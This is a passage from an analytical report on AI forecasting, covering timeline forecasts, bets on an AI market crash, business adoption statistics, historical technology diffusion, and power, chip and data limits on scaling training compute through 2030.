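In their August update, Lifland and colleagues admitted that nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, the gain is 0.5, and the forecasters estimate how long that gain takes to double. They also tried extrapolating revenue, which would give a later date if sales stalled, even if the models kept improving.

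Their November forecast of 2027 was for a different milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". Lifland and colleagues define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before METR's report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of reaching this milestone before 2029 at 50 per cent.

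Neither milestone is AGI in the usual sense, because an AI company could replace its programmers or researchers with AI that was still poor at other professions. The group uses "AGI" only for AI that can match or beat the best human experts in almost every kind of mental work.

Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts, has questions about two kinds of general AI. As of July 2026, about 1,800 forecasters put "weakly general" AI in August 2028, and about 1,900 put the first general AI system in October 2032. The weaker kind has to pass several tests, including a conversation test and an old video game. The stronger kind must also direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. A system could pass either set of tests without doing much paid work.

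Grace and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, showed how much the wording of a question affects forecasts. They surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for the research group AI Impacts. When they asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the combined answer gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. They asked other respondents when machines could fully automate every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should have been close, but they were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the survey is a poor guide to what would happen if funding collapsed.

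In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) surveyed its expert panel in April and May about AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests, said 2047.

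The 2050 median is conditional on arrival this century. With an 80 per cent chance of arrival this century, and half of that by 2050, the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. The unconditional median would therefore be later, although this calculation is approximate because it combines two medians from a panel.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or central date | Condition |
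|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI is worth more to an AI company than all its software engineers | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo); mid-2030 (Lifland) | – |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers are worth more than the best human ones working without AI | 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a list of tests | August 2028 | – |
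| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, including robotics | October 2032 | – |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 | No major disruption to science |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | 2116 | No major disruption to science |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations | 2050 (experts); 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100 |

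Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Zvi sees a substantial chance that in 2027 AI will be able to either fully automate AI research or do all digital tasks. Doing all digital tasks is close to the institute's standard, which its median expert expects AI to take more than 20 years to meet. Zvi and the median expert disagree about whether automated AI research would quickly produce AI that can do everything else.

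### Progress has surprised many forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. People who follow AI more closely have also underestimated it. Zvi reports that METR's own team did not expect to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. Ryan Greenblatt, who forecasts AI progress, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

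*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes another inaccurate forecast. The researchers had measured how long a task models can complete without first writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that this length could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes. The range is wide because the model solved nearly all the researchers' tasks.

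These misses are a reason to expect benchmark scores to rise faster than a typical expert predicts. They are weaker evidence about AGI dates, because AI can reach near-top scores on a benchmark long before it does the work the benchmark represents. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, and *AI 2027* predicted more for 2025 than occurred.

### Growth models leave little room for a slump

Economic models can cover the 2040s, which most scenarios do not reach. Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) built one for Epoch AI called *GATE*, in which investment pays for compute and better algorithms make that compute more effective. As effective compute grows, AI automates more tasks, and the extra output pays for further investment. With the model's standard settings, economic growth rises far above anything in modern history.

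In *GATE*, investment follows the path that would benefit households most over the long run, with extra costs for expanding too quickly. The model leaves out panicking investors and lenders who refuse to renew loans. Investment would fall only if spending less were better for households, so *GATE* can't show what a crash would do.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025), a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, made a more cautious forecast in *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*. It estimated how much of today's work generative AI could do and how much labour cost that would save. From these estimates, it projected that AI would raise American output by 1.5 per cent by 2035, nearly 3 per cent by 2055 and 3.7 per cent by 2075. The boost to annual growth peaks at about 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then fades. AI investment does not drive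 this projection, so a slump could affect it only by slowing adoption or reducing the savings.

The results differ so much mainly because *GATE* allows AI to take over nearly all tasks, while Penn Wharton bases its estimate on what generative AI can do in existing jobs. Neither result is evidence about which assumption is right.

In 2023, an AI governance researcher built a simpler model that includes spending explicitly. It assumes that transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would need 10^35 FLOP of training compute with 2022 methods. It also assumes that spending on the largest training run doubles every 6 to 10 months until it reaches $10 billion and then stops growing, while chips and algorithms continue to improve. The model gives a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040 and an 80 per cent chance by 2045.

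In a model like this, a lasting slump lowers the spending ceiling. If better chips and algorithms together double what a dollar buys every year, halving the ceiling delays a given training run by one year. Cutting it to a tenth delays the run by log₂(10), or about 3.3, years. The real delay could be longer, because laboratories also need compute to find better algorithms.

### Bets on a crash

The same researcher put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5 per cent, defining it as a fall of at least half in annual worldwide investment in AI. The researcher argued that earlier winters followed results that fell far short of expectations, whereas current systems were already impressive and popular. ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in two months.

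Several readers thought 5 per cent was much too low for that definition. One put the chance above 30 per cent and pointed out that the dot-com crash would probably have met the same test, even though internet use kept growing afterwards. Corporate investment in AI fell by 49 per cent from 2014 to 2015, and few people remember that as a winter. By early December 2026 total investment had not seen a similar fall, since the largest builders of data centres still planned to spend heavily in 2027.

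Remmelt, a forum user who wants tighter restrictions on AI companies, was far more confident of a crash. In August 2024, in the discussion *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts*, Remmelt gave at least an 80 per cent chance that AI investment would fall greatly within five years and that AI shares would crash, with both declines lasting at least three months. Remmelt later raised the estimate to 90 per cent, then cut it to 40 per cent because technology executives had gained influence over the American government. It went back up to 70 per cent after Microsoft cancelled data-centre deals and OpenAI's newest model disappointed Remmelt.

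So far only the fall in share prices fits this forecast. The fall began in October 2026 and had not yet lasted three months by early December, and investment had not slumped. The forecast runs until August 2029 and sets no threshold for a "large" reduction, so people could still disagree then about whether it came true.

In *Who wants to bet me $25k at 1:7 odds*, Remmelt (2025) also offered to bet on a crash within a year. Remmelt would pay $3,125 if there was no crash and receive $25,000 if there was one. Those terms favour Remmelt if the chance of a crash is above 3,125 / 28,125, or about 11 per cent. One commenter called such odds bullish on AI, arguing that a crash in the whole stock market was already more likely than one in seven.

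A month later Remmelt and Marcus, in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, agreed on $5,000 against $25,000, which breaks even at 16.7 per cent. They would count it as a crash if at least two of three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

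Remmelt thought the chance of winning the bet was about a quarter, which gave an expected gain of $2,500. Marcus, an experienced trader and forecaster, put Remmelt's chance at about 4 per cent, which gave Marcus an expected gain of $3,800. Remmelt later lowered the estimate to one in eight, which turned Remmelt's expected gain into an expected loss of $1,250.

Marcus had effectively won by early 2026. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* calculated that OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and that both laboratories had already passed their thresholds for 2026 as well. Marcus agreed and asked for payment. AI shares fell steeply that autumn, but this did not affect the bet, which was about revenue. Remmelt had expected investors to pull out while most customers kept paying, and he could not have won the bet through a crash of that kind.

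Prediction markets can have the same weakness. In *Will there be an AI bubble*, people trading with play money gave a 65 per cent chance that economists would come to agree that markets had significantly overvalued AI companies at some point this decade. This is not the probability of a crash, since economists could agree without one or still disagree long after one.

### What option prices implied about Nvidia

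In 2024 the writer Benjamin Todd used option prices to estimate that Nvidia's shares had about a 15 per cent chance of falling by more than half in a year. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share later at a fixed price, and it costs more when traders expect the share price to swing widely. Its price therefore implies a volatility, a measure of how far the share is likely to move in a year. Nvidia's implied volatility was about 60 per cent.

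The usual calculation assumes that the logarithm of the price change follows a normal distribution:

chance of losing more than half = Φ((ln 0.5 − m) / σ)

σ is the volatility, 0.6, and m is the median return on the logarithmic scale. Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. If the median return is zero, that value is −0.693 / 0.6 = −1.16, and the chance is about 12 per cent.

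However, a few very large gains pull the average return above the median. If the average return is zero, the median must be negative, at m = −σ²/2 = −0.18, a loss of about 16 per cent. The value is then −0.86, which gives a chance of about 20 per cent. Todd's 15 per cent lies between the two results. Investors often pay extra for protection against a crash, so option prices may overstate the real risk. But a normal distribution understates how often extreme falls happen.

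The formula covers only the price at the end of the year. With a median return of zero, the chance that the price halves at some point during the year is 25 per cent, about twice the chance that it ends the year down by at least half. Nvidia's share price almost halved in 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* gives a 12-month high of $243.37 and a low of $124.50 on 20 November, a fall of 49 per cent. On 4 December the shares were still more than 43 per cent below the high, according to the German market report *Nvidia Aktie stürzt über 8 Prozent ab* (2026).

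A fall of that size was well within what option traders had allowed for in 2024, and a fall of any given size is more likely when measured from a peak than from a date chosen in advance. The fall also reflected more than doubts about AI, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

Todd also thought that AI shares could fall while models were still improving, perhaps just because AI revenue failed to double in a year. A smaller disappointment contributed to a sell-off on 4 December. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) links that day's losses partly to a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was missing its internal revenue targets. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) puts OpenAI's run rate (its recent revenue multiplied up to a full year) at about $50 billion. That was nearly 20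 per cent below target but about two and a half times the figure for late 2025.

Todd guessed that if AI share prices halved, his estimate of the time until transformative AI might lengthen by a couple of years, partly because start-ups without revenue would struggle to raise money. In the simple model from 2023, a two-year delay would require spending on the largest training runs to stay about three-quarters below its expected level. Nvidia's share price nearly halved without any such cut in spending.

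## How fast AI is being taken up, and how long earlier technologies took

Forecasts of what AI will be able to do don't cover how soon people will use it, and even current use is hard to measure. At the end of 2025, three American surveys put the use of AI by businesses or their workers at 18, 41 and 78 per cent. All three figures could be right, because the surveys measured different things.

### What each survey counts

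The lowest figure comes from the Census Bureau, which asks roughly 200,000 businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares it with the other two. The 41 per cent is the share of workers who said they used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in their jobs. The 78 per cent is the share of the labour force at firms whose executives said the firm used AI. A company with 10,000 staff and a handful of AI users counts as one firm in the Census survey but as 10,000 workers in the executives' figure.

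American firms with at least 250 employees use AI the most. They make up 0.9 per cent of firms but employ 56 per cent of workers, so weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share using AI from 18 per cent to 32 per cent, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). Allen reports that only 12 per cent of workers used generative AI every day at work.

In November 2025 the Census Bureau also changed its question from whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services" to whether it used AI in any business function. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the Bureau's explanation that some firms had answered no even though they used AI for hiring or accounting. Allen's figures imply a rate of just under 10 per cent in September 2025, so the new wording nearly doubled the measured rate. A graph that joins the two series therefore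 shows a surge caused by the change in wording.

The old series seemed to stall just before the question changed. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* estimated that the employment-weighted rate had slipped to 11 per cent and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". Under the new question the rate has risen, reaching 22 per cent at the end of July 2026 (Tran, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*) and 24.6 per cent by early October, according to Census data charted in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The increase began in larger firms. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 staff. By October the rate was 40.7 per cent at firms with 250 or more, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and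 “Super Intelligence”*.

Only about a tenth of the businesses that the Bureau contacts reply, and a tenth of those don't know whether they use AI. Businesses that answer yes may also barely use it. Tran reports that about half of the firms that reported using AI in a February survey appeared not to use it for any specified task.

Payment records avoid some of these problems. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) states that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. That figure appears to come from Ramp, a financial technology company whose customers are not a random sample of businesses. Payment records also miss free tools and include subscriptions that nobody uses.

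ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025, but that figure is an even poorer measure of business use. It includes anyone who used the service in a week, for any purpose, and leaves out rival products. In Allen's data, about half of Americans used generative AI outside work, while a smaller share of workers used it in their jobs.

Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* summarises a 2026 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly used AI in at least one function. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. Only 37 per cent of all respondents reported any positive effect on operating profit. Respondents judged the effect themselves,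 and an effect of any size counted, so the survey can't show how much profit AI has added.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found even less effect. In total, 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

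### More code, but not much more software

Programmers have taken up AI faster than most workers, and their tools record what they do, so software is the best place to look for a gap between activity and output.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured as merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a batch of code changes that a programmer submits for checking, and merging adds it to the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. It compares each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI. To remove company-wide trends, it also uses data on colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months.

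Pull requests per active developer reached 2.09 times the earlier level only in the tenth month. After removing company-wide trends, the researchers estimated that AI had multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, but most of the gain came over the following months. In code repositories started before 2022, the gain was small and not statistically significant.

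The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. People reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and AI programs reviewed most of the rest. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is mild evidence that quality held up. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

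The size of the gain is uncertain. Two stricter methods put the average effect at only 14 to 18 per cent, and neither estimate was significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company put no limit on AI spending and had many new repositories, so other firms would probably gain less.

Pull requests are only an intermediate step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. With all generations of tools combined, developers made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of changes). They worked on 50 per cent more projects but published only 30 per cent more releases, the finished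 versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit their data, the model has this form:

output = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In the model, A is the output of the previous stage and H is human effort at the current one, both relative to their level before AI. If A grows without limit while H stays at 1, output can't exceed 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59 per cent. The early autocomplete tools raised lines of code by 228 per cent. Applying the formula five times to that increase gives a 9 per cent rise in releases. The measured rise was 10 per cent, but this doesn't test the model independently, because the researchers fitted it to the same data. Newer agents raise output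 at the middle stages by more than the model predicts, because they do some of the later work themselves.

Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. These apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could provide much of the benefit.

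He et al. found that gains grew as developers accumulated experience with AI, but they couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of improvements in the models. Demirer et al. attribute the growing effect of agents mainly to better models. If they are right, a slump that stopped new models would also stop much of the growth in output. If experience matters more, output could keep rising for some time with existing models.

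### Extending the Census figures to 80 per cent

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people use them at first, growth is fastest when half of the eventual users have joined, and it then slows as fewer people are left to join. The simplest such curve is the logistic. On this curve, if everyone eventually adopts the technology, the odds of adoption (the share who use it divided by the share who don't) grow at a constant percentage rate.

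The Census rate was 18 per cent for the period from November 2025 to January 2026 and 22 per cent at the end of July 2026. Dating the first figure to November, the start of its period, puts the two eight months apart. The calculation then has three steps:

- The odds rose from 0.18 / 0.82 = 0.2195 to 0.22 / 0.78 = 0.2821, which is growth of ln(0.2821 / 0.2195) / 8 = 0.0313 a month.
- At 80 per cent adoption the odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
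- Getting from 0.2821 to 4 takes ln(4 / 0.2821) / 0.0313, or about 85 months.

Eighty-five months after July 2026 is August 2033. However, a logistic curve has three unknowns: its ceiling, its speed and its midpoint. Two points can't determine all three, so the calculation simply assumes a ceiling of 100 per cent. They can't show that the curve is S-shaped either. Small changes to the assumptions move the date by years:

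| Assumption | Date when adoption reaches 80% |
|---|---|
| Logistic, 18% to 22%, ceiling of 100% | August 2033 |
| The same, allowing for rounding in both figures | Early 2032 to early 2036 |
| The same, ceiling of 90% | Late 2034 |
| The same, ceiling of 60% | Never |
| Straight line through the two points | Early 2036 |
| Logistic, 18% dated to the end of 2025 instead, ceiling of 100% | Autumn 2032 |
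| Logistic, 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 | Autumn 2031 |

Even a perfectly random sample of 20,000 firms would have a margin of error of about half a percentage point, as large as the rounding. Uncertainty about how many firms will ever use AI may matter more. Garcia Luna (2026) reports in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that most businesses without AI say it doesn't apply to their operations. They could change their minds, as many did about websites, but the survey can't show how many will.

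Firms' own plans are a better guide to the next few months. The think tank EIG noticed that expected use began to climb in August 2024 and that actual use began rising faster six months later. In July 2026 firms expected a rise of 3 percentage points within six months, and the Census rate had risen almost that much by October.

Even if 80 per cent of firms use AI in 2033, they may not use it for much. If half of those firms still had no specified task for it, only 40 per cent of all firms would be using AI for a specified task. Deployment can also grow without a rise in adoption. The company that He and colleagues studied counted as one AI-using firm throughout, while its spending per developer rose twentyfold.

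### Why electric factories took decades

Electricity is the usual comparison for a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted it. In 1899, almost two decades after Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920.

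A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners built factories with several floors to keep the shafts short, and placed machines according to how much power they needed. When they bought electric motors, many replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else.

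The larger gains came from giving each machine its own electric motor. Factories could then be lighter, single-story buildings, with machines arranged in the order of the work, and a worker could stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required a new building or a complete refit, and the old factories still made money, so expanding industries that were building new plants anyway switched first. David attributes about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s to electrification.

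Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured delays more widely in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), using data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. In their model, a country adopts a technology once the benefit exceeds the cost of introducing it, so countries with high barriers start later. They inferred each starting date from the curve of later use, which is steepest soon after adoption. The average country started using a technology 45 years after its invention, but the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

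The 45-year average is a poor forecast for AI. It includes steamships and the telegraph, and it covers poor countries as well as the rich ones where most inventions began. It also measures when a country starts to use a technology, and people in most countries already use AI. How long AI will take to go from first use to heavy use is still unknown. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* notes that generative AI is spreading quickly, at about the same pace as personal computers in the 1980s.

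*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, offers a reason why even heavy use of a new technology may not show up in economic statistics at first. To benefit from the technology, a firm must train staff and redesign its work. Statisticians count the hours and money this takes but mostly don't count the result as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a day, and it assigns 10 of them to redesigning its work around AI. Measured output falls to 90, so productivity seems to fall by 10 per cent, even though the 10 workers are building something valuable. After the redesign, the same 100 workers produce 120 units. Statisticians then overstate the gain, because they leave the earlier investment out of the firm's capital. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson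 estimated that American productivity would have been 15.9 per cent above the official level at the end of 2017 if such investment in computers and software had been included.

The J-curve fits reports from executives who have seen no gains so far but expect some soon. Productivity would also be flat if AI had little effect, so the theory needs evidence that firms are investing in reorganisation.

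### Will reorganising work take as long this time?

There are good reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity did. It reaches people through computers and phones they already have, so nobody has to run a new wire to each user. A firm can try it for a small monthly fee, and when a developer releases a better model, customers can switch to it almost at once. Firms also don't have to wait for office procedures to wear out, as they did with factory buildings, before it makes sense to replace them.

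On the other hand, cheap access may only bring the difficult part of adoption sooner. *AI as Normal Technology* takes this view, and much of the current evidence fits it. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) found that AI was used by at least a fifth of workers in more than 80 per cent of occupations, but by at least half of workers in less than 3 per cent of tasks. The gain in old code repositories was small, which resembles the problem of the old factories, and reviewers became a bottleneck even at a company that was eager to change.

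But that company reorganised its code reviews within months, so computer work will probably take less time to rearrange than factories did. Hospitals and other places with strict rules could still take decades. New firms built around AI may replace older ones. That would be slower than changing software, but it wouldn't require every existing firm to reorganise.

Better data could show which of these explanations fits better. The Census Bureau surveys the same business four or five times a year and now asks about training and changes to workflow. Researchers could use the answers to track how sales per worker change after a firm first uses AI. If access sets the pace, productivity should rise soon after firms adopt AI or get a better model, including at old firms that keep their procedures. If reorganisation sets the pace, the gains should come later and mainly at firms that changed how they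 work. A company could test this by giving a new model to randomly chosen teams and new procedures to others, then counting the finished products that customers use.

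## Physical, technical and political limits on scaling

Most forecasts of much more capable AI assume that developers will keep multiplying the compute they use. An obstacle to this growth can be a hard limit, beyond which more money brings no more growth. It can also be a rising cost, which lets growth continue for as long as somebody will pay. Or it can be a delay, which holds growth up even when the money is there, as when a finished data centre has to wait for a power line. Some obstacles are both a cost and a delay, such as a shortage of memory chips, which keeps prices high until manufacturers open new factories.

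### What looked possible by 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that the largest training run technically feasible by the end of the decade would use about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute behind GPT-4. The paper left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars that the chips and buildings would cost.

The researchers worked out separately how large a run each of four constraints would allow. They expected power to bind first and chips second.

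| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, as estimated in 2024 (FLOP) | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | Largest sites draw about 1 gigawatt; the run needs about 6 |
| Chips | 1 × 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | Compute of new chips growing 2.5-fold a year; memory scarce |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | More training on tasks that software can check |
| Latency (signal delays) | 3 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^32 | Still distant; some models trained across several clusters |

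The largest training run with a public compute estimate was for Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 400 times as large. Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a 400-fold increase would take ln 400 / ln 5 = 3.7 years, until spring 2029. At threefold a year, it would take ln 400 / ln 3 = 5.5 years, until around the end of 2030.

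The starting point is more than a year old. No public estimate appears to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, so outsiders can't check whether growth has stayed at fivefold. If it has, the largest run of July 2026 used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Part of that growth can't last because it comes from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that developers had made their runs about 1.4 times as long each year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because better chips and methods keep arriving during the run. On the current trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90 per cent interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, fivefold annual growth would fall to 3.6-fold (5 / 1.4) unless developers add chips faster. If the change comes at the start of 2027, the 2 × 10^29 run would slip from spring to autumn 2029.

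### Power is mostly a matter of waiting

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1, a model that Meta trained on 16,000 chips drawing 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, less precise arithmetic to halve the power needed, and runs to last three times as long. Together these reduce the power by a factor of 24, so the 2030 run would draw about 200 times as much as the Llama 3.1 run, or nearly 6 gigawatts. In a later paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, Epoch AI estimated 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030.

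Six gigawatts is only about half a per cent of American generating capacity, but connecting it in time is hard. A gas plant or solar farm takes less than two years to build, but in 2024 new power plants in the United States waited an average of five years for a grid connection. New transmission lines took about ten years, and transformers up to two. Some companies avoid the queue by putting data centres next to power stations. Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant beside its campus in Pennsylvania, but two utilities tried to limit the supply to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid paying its share of the grid's costs.

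The price of power is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI calculated that if developers had to pay to build the new power plants as well as run them, power in 2030 would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips. A company that can afford the chips can probably afford the power too.

Data centres go up faster than the grid around them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the construction time for a gigawatt site at about 2.1 years. Researchers compare sites' computing power in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s.

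The computing capacity of the largest site doubled every seven months from August 2024, but Epoch AI expects nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should then reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, while the 2 × 10^29 run would need almost 20 million. If the largest site's capacity grew from Hyperion's level at the earlier pace of 3.3-fold a year, one site would be large enough by about mid-2029. That pace is estimated from only ten observations, and Epoch AI's tests of the noise in them gave rates from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year, which would move the date to early 2030 or early 2029.

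### The laboratories are outgrowing the supply of chips

Epoch AI assumed in 2024 that one laboratory could get at most about a fifth of the world's AI chips. On that assumption, a training run that needs 20 million H100-equivalents requires a world total of about 100 million. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the total had tripled that year. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If it keeps growing at that rate, the world total will pass 100 million during 2027.

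So there should be enough chips for one such run. But training compute can't go on growing fivefold a year if new supply grows only 2.5-fold. Laboratories have outpaced supply so far partly because they started with a small share of the world's compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15 to 20 per cent at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 per cent within five.

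After that they can grow hardly any faster than the world total. To keep up fourfold growth, companies would have to more than double their capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had started to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending stayed flat, the stock of compute would still grow for years, because companies would keep buying chips and performance per dollar has recently risen by about 49 per cent a year.

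Memory is a more immediate problem. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the processor with data very quickly, and by 2024 manufacturers had sold nearly all they could make until 2026. They increased production partly by switching capacity from ordinary memory. Alderson, who writes a personal blog, reports in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of DDR5, a common type of computer memory, rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. Alderson expects shortages of AI capacity to get worse until many new chip factories open in 2028.

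These shortages affect people who use AI as well as those who train it. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a chip must read the model's parameters and the stored conversation from memory, and the processor often sits idle during these reads. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated that if all of Nvidia's newest chips sold by the end of 2025 ran one open-weight model, they could generate about 20 billion tokens a second for requests of 8,000 tokens. They could generate only 500 million a second for requests of 128,000 tokens, which are typical of heavy use by AI agents.

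Epoch AI estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, which fits a shortage. In November, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gave a higher estimate of supply growth, with capacity for running agents up 4.6-fold in a year and compute up 2.6-fold. The 4.6-fold increase is still less than half the estimated growth in demand.

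### Training can spread across distant sites

A developer that can't get 6 gigawatts in one place could link several data centres. During training, the chips process a batch of data, exchange results and adjust the model before starting the next batch. The time signals take to travel, called latency, therefore limits how many batches fit into a training run.

Epoch AI tested a pessimistic case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connects data centres across the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go around the loop, and each batch needs two trips, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, that allows a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP, 300 times the 2030 figure. Delays between chips within a data centre are the tighter limit, but they still allow at least 3 × 10^30 FLOP.

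Developers trained both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 across more than one cluster of chips, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Linking separate campuses was still uncommon in mid-2026, and developers had demonstrated it only on runs smaller than the largest.

### When human-written text runs out

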